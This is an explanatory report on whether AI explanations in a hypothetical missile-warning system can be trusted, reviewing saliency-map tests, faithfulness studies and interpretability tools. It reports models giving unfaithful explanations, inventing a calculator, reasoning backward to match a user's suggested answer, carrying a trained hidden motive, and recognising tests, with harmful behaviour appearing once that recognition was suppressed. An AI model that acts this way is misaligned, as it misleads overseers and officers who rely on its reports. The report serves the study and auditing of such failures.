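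A developer could train the language model on thousands of the detector's past inputs and outputs until its explanations predicted the detector's behaviour well. Rudin argues that this still would not make the explanations faithful, because an explainer can match a model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a simple formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may have used only factors that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history.

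If the missiles whose plumes burn longest also burn brightest, an explainer could attribute a detection to brightness when the detector responds only to burn time. The explanation would fit almost every recorded launch but fail on a new missile with a bright, short burn, when the officer would most need it.

### Heat maps and the tests some of them failed

Engineers can also examine the detector directly with a heat map, or saliency map, which marks the parts of an image that influenced the output. The basic version calculates how much the detector's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. For a simple score with two inputs,

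f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

the calculation returns w₁ and w₂, which are exactly the weights that the score uses. In a deep network the result holds only for small changes around one particular image, and the maps tend to look noisy. Researchers therefore developed variants that look cleaner.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that some of the cleaner maps revealed almost nothing about the network. In one test, they replaced the network's learned parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of them. That network could only guess at new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained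 one.

The basic maps passed, as did a method called GradCAM. Two others, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps after the researchers randomized the network. Their maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Two further methods gave mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after randomization, but the maps no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for or against the answer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) adds that many methods produced a sensible-looking map of a handwritten zero for a network trained on random labels.

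One of the methods with mixed results deserves particular caution in missile warning. It multiplies each pixel's influence by the pixel's brightness, so dark areas score close to zero whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues found this problem especially prominent in images with an empty background. An infrared frame with one bright plume against a dark background is much like those images, so the map would highlight the plume even if the detector had learned nothing about missiles.

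Newer methods do better. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) presents maps that change as they should when researchers randomize the network. New classifiers trained on images with the highlighted pixels removed were also much less accurate. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes a classifier designed to show how each patch of an image contributes to the classification, and its maps also change under randomization. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats passing the randomization test as necessary, not as proof that a method's maps are right.

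Even a correct heat map shows only which part of the image the detector responded to, not how it used that part. In an example Wood takes from Rudin, the maps for "husky" and "flute" highlight much the same areas of a photo of a husky. Similarly, a map that highlights a plume fits "intercontinental missile" and "space rocket" equally well. Heat maps are most useful to testers, who can use them to spot a detector that responds to the wrong place, such as a label in the corner of an X-ray.

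### One model that takes in the data and writes the reasons

Vision-language models process images and text in one network. If such a model produced the 80%, its explanation could in principle be faithful to the whole process, including how it recognized the plume, because the same network also writes the text. But experiments suggest that these models often leave out of their explanations what they responded to in an image.

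In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of a shape in an image, after adding marks suggesting a wrong answer. They used 50 scenes that Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with public parameters, had answered correctly without the marks. With the marks, it chose the wrong colour in 44 scenes, and in 40 of those its explanation did not mention the marks. In one scene, it called a purple polygon red. An infrared frame could contain similar marks, such as a box that tracking software draws around a hot spot.

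The researchers then added a written hint that endorsed the same wrong answer, and errors rose to 49. Only six of the 49 explanations now mentioned neither cue, but 35 mentioned only the written hint and eight mentioned the marks. An officer who read that the model had considered a written report would not learn that a box on the image had also influenced it.

Asking the model to state its evidence and acknowledge any cues led it to disclose more but did not make it more accurate. On 40 matched scenes, unacknowledged errors fell from six to zero, while total errors stayed at 39. The disclosure would still help an officer, who could discount the answer, but a buyer should not expect a disclosure requirement to improve the assessments. The figures also vary a lot between models, and Qwen3.5-9B followed the marks in only eight of 48 scenes. All four models in the main experiments were fairly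 small.

Marks that endorse an answer are an artificial kind of influence. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a test closer to ordinary use, in which image-editing software removed one object from a photograph. The researchers compared eight models' answers before and after the edit on about 5,300 pairs of images. They measured the effect of the missing object as

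shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

with the sum taken over all possible answers. If a model's probabilities for three answers go from 80%, 15% and 5% to 50%, 40% and 10%, the shift is ½ × (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it causes a large shift.

Mentions and shifts were only weakly correlated. For reasoning written before the answer, the average correlation was 0.20 on one set of images and 0.13 on the other, where zero would mean no relationship. For explanations written after the answer, it was higher, at 0.30 and 0.26.

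This may be because a model can more easily pick out the objects relevant to its answer after giving it, although only text written before an answer can affect that answer. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning modes where they could, so the result may not extend to models that reason at length.

Some newer models include visual evidence in their reasoning, but this does not guarantee a faithful explanation. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found that the evidence was often inaccurate even when the answer was right, and that corrupting it hardly changed the accuracy of the answers. It attributes this to training that rewarded models for including visual evidence whether or not it was correct, and reports that a different training method made the evidence much more faithful. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) traces unfaithful explanations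 to two failures inside such models. In some cases the model's attention missed the relevant part of the image, and in others the model attended to the right part but wrote a plausible account that contradicted it. A cropped picture of the plume beside the 80% would therefore be worth examining as evidence, but it would not show that the model had used it.

### Asking the model about a missing sensor

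The officer in the invented case has no radar data yet, so it would help to know whether that data might change the model's assessment. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, put this kind of question to ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They withheld one of two inputs, asked each model what it would answer if it had both, and then supplied the missing input.

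In one task, the models answered questions about a road scene from three of a car's six cameras. They predicted that seeing the other three would change their answer on a median of 1.8% of questions, but it changed their answer on 28.7%. In another task, they named a film's genres from either its poster or its plot summary. They predicted that seeing the other one would change their answer in 9.6% of cases, but it did in 70.1%.

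The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because they had to give a single answer, and the current answer is still the best guess if new evidence has a 29% chance of changing it. The prompt also described repeating the current answer as normal if the missing input would add nothing. When the researchers removed that wording for two models, the median share of predicted changes on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. An officer would do better to ask for the probability that radar will change the assessment.

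Javadov and colleagues also asked models whether the available evidence was sufficient, which avoids part of this problem. When models rated the evidence on the road scenes as insufficient, adding the missing cameras changed the answer in a median of 100% of cases. But the models gave this warning in only 58.6% of the cases where the answer changed, and in only 13.9% on the film task. An officer should therefore take seriously a model's warning that radar data are needed, but give little weight to a statement that the satellite data are enough.

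The road scenes also provide some evidence in the models' favor. When a model's explanation attributed the answer to one set of cameras, that set contained the relevant evidence 97.3% of the time. However, there were only 55 questions, and naming the right cameras does not prove that the answer depended on them.

Once radar data arrive, a single model might write that infrared and radar each support, on their own, the conclusion that an attack is under way. This would reassure officers because it appears to satisfy dual phenomenology. Javadov and colleagues tested such claims with a maths problem presented both as text and as a picture. The models' explanations implied that either version alone would have led to the same answer in 88.3% of cases, but this was true in only 54.6%. On the road scenes, the models made the claim less often than it was true. Testers can check such claims by running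 the model on each sensor's data separately.

Using a single model for both sensors also makes their evidence less independent, because one error in the network can cause it to misread both at once. Its explanation would then list two sensors, even though the officer is in effect relying on one model's interpretation. Using a separate detector for each sensor avoids this.

### Stated reasons in a driving model

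Some self-driving systems already turn camera images into an action and a written reason. In the workshop paper *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) tested one such system, Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, on 100 driving clips, running it three times on each. In this system, a vision-language model writes the reason, and a separate component generates the car's path from the same visual information. The design falls between a single model that produces both and a language model that describes another program's output.

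The system's overall fidelity score was 42.5%, the average of two scores for the reasons it gave: 35.3% for naming the right vehicles and people nearby, and 49.6% for stating an action that matched the planned path. The score for naming vehicles and people compares the text with the scene, so it measures accuracy and completeness more than faithfulness. For example, a reason could score badly for omitting a pedestrian who had no effect on the path. The mismatches with the path are more troubling, because the planned path kept going in 37.9% of the cases where the stated action was to stop.

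Mayumu and colleagues then blurred the front camera's images and covered 10% of them. In 14.3% of runs, the path changed but the stated reason stayed identical. The equivalent in the invented case would be the figure falling from 80% to 50% on a degraded infrared frame while the screen still showed the same three reasons.

Both the path and the reason changed in 83.4% of runs, and the researchers classed these runs as faithful. That seems too generous, because for 88 of the 100 clips the system gave different reasons for the same images when only the random seed changed. Some of the reasons may therefore have changed by chance. A warning centre that ran this test would need to compare the results on degraded frames with those from repeated runs on the original frames.

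One result does support using such explanations as a warning sign. The average error in the path was 34.5% higher when the reasons fitted the scene and the path poorly. If a reason contradicts the satellite track, an officer may be right to distrust the figure too.

### A language model reasoning over detector reports

In the remaining design, the language model receives the output of conventional detectors instead of raw sensor data. That output might be "three heat sources, first detected 03:10 GMT, heading north, best match intercontinental missile, score 0.93". The language model uses it together with the intelligence reports to infer what the launches probably mean.

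The language model then uses only text, which the officer can also read. Its explanation can faithfully describe the whole process from the reports to the 80%. It can also be unfaithful in the same ways as any explanation of a text problem, and testers can check it with the same methods. The remaining opacity is in the detectors, because a neural network's "score 0.93" is as hard to explain as before.

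The design also loses information, because a language model that reads only detector reports cannot check whether the heat sources look like sunlight on clouds. The Soviet false alarm of 1983 would have reached it as a report of missile launches, and even sound reasoning from that report could have led to the wrong conclusion. Detectors could reduce this risk by also reporting their scores for other explanations, such as a space launch or reflected sunlight, and by attaching the image frames.

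### Detectors built to be understandable

If the detector is where the opacity remains, a government could buy one that people can understand without a separate explainer. Rudin recommends this for all high-stakes decisions, because the explanation is then the computation itself. The simplest kind is a short list of if-then rules, which an algorithm finds by minimizing

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

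The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule. At 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rule lists suit data that other software has already turned into meaningful measurements, such as the speed and altitude of a missile track, but not raw infrared frames, where no single pixel is meaningful by itself.

For images, Rudin describes networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images, called prototypes. The network identifies a bird by how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known species, then adds up the weighted similarities. A plume detector could do the same with recorded launches. Suppose that the new plume has a similarity of 0.9 to the early burn of a recorded intercontinental missile, with a weight of 2, and of 0.8 to the missile's change of stages, with a weight of 1:

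2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

If the total for a space rocket is 2.3, an analyst can see that the match is close and compare the recordings side by side. A missile unlike any in the recordings should score low against all of them, which would also be useful to know.

The analyst can see which recordings the detector used, but still cannot always tell why it rated them as similar, because the network learns what counts as similar. It might rate two plumes as alike because the same sensor flaw affected both recordings.

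### Whether understandable models perform worse

Saltini writes that models become less transparent as they become more complex and capable, and that models designed to be transparent tend to perform worse. If she is right, a government that wants detection models it can understand may have to accept more missed launches or false alarms.

Rudin calls it a myth that there must be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The recidivism tool COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet three rules based on age and past crimes predict rearrest about equally well. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data. She also criticizes a well-known chart of the trade-off from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, because it wasn't based on any data.

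She also offers a theoretical reason. A limited set of data usually allows many models with almost the same accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably simple enough to understand. This makes accurate, understandable models likely in many fields, but it does not guarantee one in any particular field or show how to find it.

Most of Rudin's examples involve tables of meaningful measurements. She concedes that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that understandable models can take considerable effort and expertise to build. The prototype networks were "approximately as accurate" as the ordinary networks they came from, but harder to train. Her evidence predates current language models and doesn't cover systems that have to interpret intelligence reports written in ordinary prose. The case against a trade-off is therefore strong for missile tracks,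 promising for plumes and weak for general-purpose language models.

Saltini extends the claim to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a trained network computes its outputs, but this seems mistaken. Examining a network does not change its parameters, so its answers and accuracy stay the same, just as calculating a heat map does not change a detector's score. The work takes time and computing power, and the results may be incomplete. Performance would fall only if engineers then altered the network or replaced part of it with a simpler approximation. Saltini's own note describes the method as reverse-engineering, and she cites no evidence that it lowers performance.

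A small loss of accuracy could also be worth accepting. For example, an opaque detector might misclassify 10 of 1,000 recorded launches and an understandable one 15. If analysts could use the prototypes to spot six of the 15 errors but could spot none of the opaque detector's 10, the understandable detector would leave nine errors instead of 10. That advantage would disappear if the analysts also overruled two correct classifications, so a buyer would have to test the detector and its users together.

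Rudin suggests that anyone who introduces an opaque model should have to report how accurate the understandable alternatives are. The Pentagon could require this of contractors for plume classification, since missile tests and space launches provide real recordings for comparing the two kinds of model.

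## Checking explanations against the inside of the model

A government that buys an opaque model can still have engineers examine the model's internal computation with interpretability tools, which don't rely on what the model writes about itself. In the invented case, these tools might confirm that the plume, the heading and the alert state contributed to the 80%, or reveal that most of the 80% came from the senior analyst's note.

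Engineers who have a model's parameters can record every number it computes, repeat a run exactly, and change any of those numbers during a run to see how that affects the answer. Neuroscientists have far less access to a brain. But the recording consists of billions of unlabelled numbers, and someone has to work out what they represent before it can help explain the answer.

### From neurons to features

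A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Many of them come from neurons, small units that add up their inputs and pass on a result. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, rather than only to missiles or only to drills, which makes them harder to interpret. The usual explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept across many neurons.

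*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to get around this problem. They trained a second network to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using a much larger set of units, called features. The training penalized the network for having many features active at once, which tends to give each feature a meaning that people can recognize. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. If those passages all concern Texas, they label it "Texas".

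The researchers then draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another on the way to a single output token. For any one prompt, the influences on a feature simply add up:

input to a feature = sum of (activity of each earlier feature × weight of its connection)

Suppose a warning model's "attack" feature has three inputs. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the plume contributes 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, the heading 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the analyst's note 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. The note supplies 56% of the 4.3 total, so an explanation that mentioned only the plume and the heading would leave out more than half of what activated the feature.

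A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt, so software removes the weaker ones and researchers group related features by hand. The simplified graph describes the second network, which only imitates the model. To test whether it also describes the model itself, the researchers suppress or activate features in the model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

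In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. In one test, they prompted the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model output "Sacramento", so the intermediate step affected the answer.

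### How the model added 36 and 59

The same researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and traced how it reached 95. Two main paths ran in parallel:

1. One path estimated the size of the answer. It treated the numbers as roughly 36 and roughly 60, and arrived at a sum near 92.
2. The other path dealt only with the last digits. It recognized a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and used a memorized rule that their sum ends in 5.
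3. The model combined the two results. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its explanation was that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, and it is correct, but the graph contained nothing like it. The researchers also traced the 95 within the longer conversation, in case the model had calculated it differently there, and found the same features.

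The model seems to have learned to add and to explain addition through separate processes. Training on examples of addition produced the two paths it uses to add, while training on human explanations taught it what people write when asked how they added.

The unfaithful explanation does no harm to a person who wants the sum, because anyone can check that 36 and 59 make 95. But it would mislead a tester looking for where the model might fail. A tester relying on the schoolbook account would try sums with a lot of carrying, while one relying on the graph would check whether the rough estimate stays within about five of the true answer, since a larger error could make the model pick the wrong number ending in 5. A warning officer is worse off than either the person who wants the sum or the tester, because the officer has no independent way to check the 80% and no time to test for failures.

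### An answer worked out backwards

In the addition example, the model wrote its explanation after giving the answer. Lindsey and colleagues also traced three chains of thought, in which the model wrote out its steps before answering.

In one case, the model needed the square root of 0.64. The graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied, so this part of the reasoning was faithful. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers conclude that it was probably guessing, but they cannot rule out a calculation that their method missed.

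The third chain involved the same cosine, but the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. After finding the cosine, the model had to multiply it by 5. In the graph, features for the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5 led to 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which the model wrote down as the cosine. It then multiplied by 5 and got 4, so a reader would see a calculation that happened to confirm the user's work.

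Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for division by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. The researchers also varied the suggested answer, and the model's reasoning kept ending at whatever number the user gave. When they varied the suggested answer for the square root, the model always ended with the correct result.

A warning model could treat the analyst's note in the same way. If the note put the chance of attack at 80%, the model might work backward to two figures that multiply to about 80%, writing that the plume is 90% likely to come from an intercontinental missile and that such a launch is 89% likely to be hostile. The officer would mistake the note and the calculation for two separate sources that agree.

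A behavioural test that varied the suggested answer would have exposed the cosine trick without any graph. The graph also shows where the hint entered the reasoning, but not why the model attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they had a clear idea of what they would find, whereas someone auditing a warning system might not.

### A diagnosis the prompt never mentioned

Their medical example is closer to a warning assessment, because the model has to infer a cause from scattered signs. They described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked the model which other symptom a doctor should ask about. It answered "visual disturbances". According to the graph, the signs had activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed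 most, followed by the blood pressure.

The graph also contained features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's question changed to one about reduced appetite, a common symptom of the bile disorder. A warning centre would want this kind of check. If suppressing the features for "attack" changed a model's question to one about notices of missile tests, that would be decent evidence that the model had been weighing an attack against a test.

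Other cases were less clear. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it was weighing one heart condition against another. They had chosen textbook symptoms, and they warn against taking such results as a reason to trust models on medical questions without experts.

### What the graphs leave out

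Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

Some of the loss comes from the second network's imperfect imitation of the model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest second network used 30 million features, about 235 of them active on each token, but still reproduced the output of the model's neurons with an error of 21.7%. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons entirely with features. The most likely next token then matched the original model's in half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest predictions. When they study a single prompt, they add the missing amounts back so that the answers match, but these additions appear in the graph as points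 that nobody can interpret. In one representative graph, features supplied 80% of the input to the graph's points, weighted by importance, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence all the way back to the prompt.

Unusual inputs make this worse. When a user asked Haiku, in scrambled capital letters, to write password-stealing software, it refused, but almost every point on the scrambled words was uninterpretable, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The inputs during a real nuclear attack would also be unlike most of the text that shaped the features.

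The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to use, a mechanism called attention. In one example, the model correctly chose option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct. A later extension of the method traces attention, though many questions about it remain open. In the invented case, a graph made with the original method might show that the analyst's note influenced the figure, but not why the model used the note and disregarded the announcement of missile tests.

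A feature can also matter by being inactive. Haiku's "can't answer" features are active by default, and familiar names switch them off. When a model makes something up, the reason may be that a feature was inactive when it should have been active, but the graphs show only active features by default. An inactive feature would also matter to an officer if a model failed to detect that one of the launches came from outside the test range.

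### Whether the interpretation is right

Even a graph with few gaps could be wrong, because two networks can produce the same output in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the second network uses the model's own mechanisms. When they removed features from the real model, the effects on other features had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graphs had assigned. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change but much worse many layers later, because errors accumulate.

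The labels are another source of error. The researchers took 12 prompts that Haiku completed with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, although many features seemed to mean "say 'during'". A feature labelled "attack likely" might similarly respond only to reports in a certain format, and a tester who relied on the label could wrongly conclude, when the feature was inactive, that the model did not expect an attack.

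A trained investigator can see the main mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to get a clear overall picture, and longer to test it. Each graph explains only one token. If the model wrote 500 tokens of reasoning before its 80%, tracing them all would take 500 to 1,000 hours, although an investigator would normally trace only the few that mattered.

The low success rate also limits how reassuring a clean result can be. Suppose a graph reveals a decisive influence a quarter of the time. This is a generous assumption, because a graph can give insight into a prompt without showing every influence on the model's response. A graph with no trace of the analyst's note is then no more reassuring than an explanation that omits the note, from a model that discloses such influences 25% of the time. Lindsey and colleagues make the same point about safety in general,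 writing that finding no problems with their present methods would justify only "a very modest update".

### Probes

A probe is a much simpler tool. It is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts one thing about them, usually with a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

Here the *a*s are activations, and training on labelled examples sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A trained probe gives its score almost instantly, because the model has already computed the activations.

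Probes can pick up information that a model's text does not convey. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which a linear probe predicted whether an answer was correct, while the language model's written confidence gave almost no information about this. If a model reports 80% confidence, a second figure for how often it is right when in a similar internal state could be more useful to an officer than another paragraph of reasons.

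The weak point is the training data. A warning centre could train a probe on exercises and space launches, where testers know the right answer, but it would have no activations from a real attack. Nobody knows whether the probe's score would mean the same thing during one.

A probe can also detect information that the model didn't use. If the analyst's note is in the input, the activations will almost certainly reflect it, and a probe could detect that whether or not the note affected the 80% figure. Testers could partly avoid this by running thousands of exercises with and without such notes, and training the probe to recognize the runs where removing the note changed the figure. The probe might still learn a pattern specific to the exercises, such as that the influential notes tended to be long.

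Someone also has to think of the influence before training a probe to detect it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simple probes may be enough to test an idea about how a model works, but expect that coming up with the right idea will often be the hardest part. Attribution graphs can suggest influences that nobody suspected, which is their main advantage over probes.

### Turning activations into text

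Other tools convert activations into words that anyone can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July, do this with what they call the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at a given layer would, on average, alter what the model goes on to write. For each layer ℓ they calculate

J = average of (change in the final layer ÷ change in layer ℓ)

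over a thousand prompts and all later positions in the text. Multiplying a new activation by J, and then applying the model's usual output step, gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more inclined to write, now or later. The averaging matters because it picks out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, whatever the current sentence happens to need.

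With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lists included words for things that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Some words referred to a bug in code the model was reading, and others described search results as an attempt to hijack its instructions. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed this part of the model's activity, the model could still write fluently and understand its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. So the activity behind these words is part of the computation, at least on harder problems.

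In the invented case, a tester could run the lens just before the model writes "80%". If "drill" or "colonel" ranked high and neither appeared in the explanation, the tester would have something to investigate. Finding no such words would prove much less. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, although extensions can handle some phrases. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and most of the model's features lie outside the part it can read. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* had already found mechanisms, such as those for addition, that the model did not describe when asked. The lens could easily miss these because it is designed to find what a model is ready to say. *J-Space*, by an outside author, reproduces a small example on a public model, but most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models.

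*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a tool that describes a model's activations in whole sentences. It uses two additional copies of the model. One writes a description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close to the original.

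This reward does not require each sentence to be true, so a false detail can remain if it does not harm the reconstruction. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives the example of a description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Readers can catch such a mistake by checking the text, but they cannot check a statement about the model's reasoning in this way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

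A third approach uses activation oracles, which are copies of the model that engineers have trained to answer questions about activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports training them on about a million examples, which took only 10 hours on one graphics processor for a model with 8 billion parameters. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers put the two options in both orders, because an oracle may tend to pick whichever comes last. A tester could ask in the same way whether the 80% rests on the satellite data or on the analyst's note.

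But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. In the invented case, it could recover the words of the analyst's note and reply that the model was following the analyst, as a person might after reading the note. The reply would seem to reveal something about the model, but it would only be an inference from the note.

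Activation oracles also have more mundane problems. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) finds that further training can make an oracle miss particular concepts that the activations contain.

Tools that describe activations in sentences also raise the question of faithfulness, because their output is another model-generated explanation and can be plausible without being faithful to the activations. Their advantage over asking the model "why?" is that testers can plant something in the activations and measure how often the tool reports it.

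### Whether a model can report its own states

Researchers have used the same technique to test models' reports about themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) made models represent a concept that was absent from their input. For the concept "all caps", he subtracted a model's activations on an ordinary text from its activations on a text in capital letters, then added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He told the model that researchers might be injecting thoughts and asked whether it noticed one.

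When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named it about 20% of the time. Other models did so less often. In the successful cases, the model reported the injection before the concept had affected any of its text, so it could not have inferred the answer from what it had written. Lindsey concludes that models have some ability to report their own states, but that this ability is highly unreliable and failures "remain the norm". Even when the model names the right concept, the rest of its report may be invention. For example, a model that correctly detected "all caps" added that the thought felt overly intense, which nobody can verify.

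Replications in public models have narrowed the finding. Macar and Yang found modest detection rates but no false alarms. Models with only basic training lacked the ability, which appeared when developers trained them further to act as assistants. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that models can detect an anomaly even when they cannot reliably identify it, and that they then tend to name a common concept. An officer could give more weight to a model's report that something unusual affected its assessment than to its account of what that was.

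Another of Lindsey's experiments is directly relevant to the officer's question "why?". He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model usually said it was an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The reply therefore depended on the model's internal state, which is evidence of some real introspection. But the model also claimed a word that Lindsey had inserted. Lindsey stresses that these conditions are artificial, and current models may do better or worse on ordinary questions about their reasons.

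### Before deployment

Interpretability tools already help find faults in models before release. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. The autoencoders also helped its researchers find the training data that made an early version of Opus 4.6 answer English questions in other languages.

To measure how much such tools help, Anthropic used an auditing game. Researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden motive, which caused dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to recipes. An auditor then had to identify the motive without access to the training data that produced it. Auditors with the autoencoders succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Auditors without them succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools.

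This is a large improvement, but the failure rate is still at least 85%. If attempts were independent, ten of them at a 15% success rate would produce at least one right answer about 80% of the time, since 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80. But the auditors would also produce eight or nine wrong answers, and would need a way to tell which one was right. A warning centre could test each answer by removing the suspected influence and rerunning the model.

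Audits may also help testers find out whether a warning model can tell that an exercise is not real. Testers learn most of what they can about such a model from exercises, and the results mean less if it can tell. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that Claude recognized it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, though Claude never mentioned a suspicion. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" with their lens during safety evaluations, and suppressing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that had not appeared before. If a warning model's activations contained "fake" during drills, testers would have reason to doubt that the figures it gives in drills predict those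 it would give in a real alert.

Some researchers expect these methods to support formal approval of AI in nuclear settings. Lee (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LoRA-Adapted Language Models for Nuclear Reactor Safety Applications*, writes about civil power stations and offers a pathway to "nuclear-grade" assurance. Lee trained a small Google model on questions about boiling water reactors, then identified the six neurons in its last layer whose activity had changed most. Training raised the score for how closely the model's wording matched reference answers from 0.027 to 0.150. Switching off all six neurons lowered it to 0.139, which undid about 9% of the improvement:

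(0.150 − 0.139) / (0.150 − 0.027) ≈ 0.09

The effect was statistically significant but accounted for only 9% of the improvement, and the score measures wording more than factual accuracy. Reactor regulators want to trace a system's behaviour in full, and on these numbers the method is far from making that possible.

The people who build these tools tend to be hopeful that the tools will improve but cautious about what they can do now. Lindsey and colleagues consider safety audits an important use and regard their own results as a lower bound on what such methods can achieve. But they also call the gaps in current understanding "unacceptably large" for anyone who needs to guarantee that a powerful model is under control, and they expect quite different methods to replace theirs.

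### During an alert

Attribution graphs are no use to an officer who has only a few minutes, since each takes an expert an hour or more. Natural language autoencoders are faster but generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe. At 100 tokens a second, a 300-token description takes three seconds, so describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token input would take more than eight hours on a single machine. A system could generate descriptions in parallel or describe only a few chosen activations, but the officer would then have to read more text of uncertain faithfulness.

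Probes and the Jacobian lens need so little computation that they could run alongside the model. The most plausible near-term use is a probe that triggers a simple caution, such as "this figure may depend heavily on an expert's opinion". The officer could then ask for a run without the note. Testers would first have to measure how often the caution appears when it should and when it should not, because officers would soon learn to ignore a caution that appeared on every assessment. None of the experiments described here measured this on warning data.

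Nobody can yet confirm to the officer that the three stated reasons are the real ones and that nothing decisive is missing. A partial account of the model's computation can reveal a hidden influence, but ruling out all hidden influences requires a nearly complete account, and the best graphs are far from complete even for short prompts.

Even in their more modest uses, all of these tools need access to a model's activations, and most need its parameters, which the leading AI companies keep private. The tools are also specific to a model, so a new version may need new features, probes and tests. Unless a contract gave government testers access to the internals of every version before it reached a command centre, they would have to rely on the developer's account of its own findings.

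## What a commander can check in an explanation

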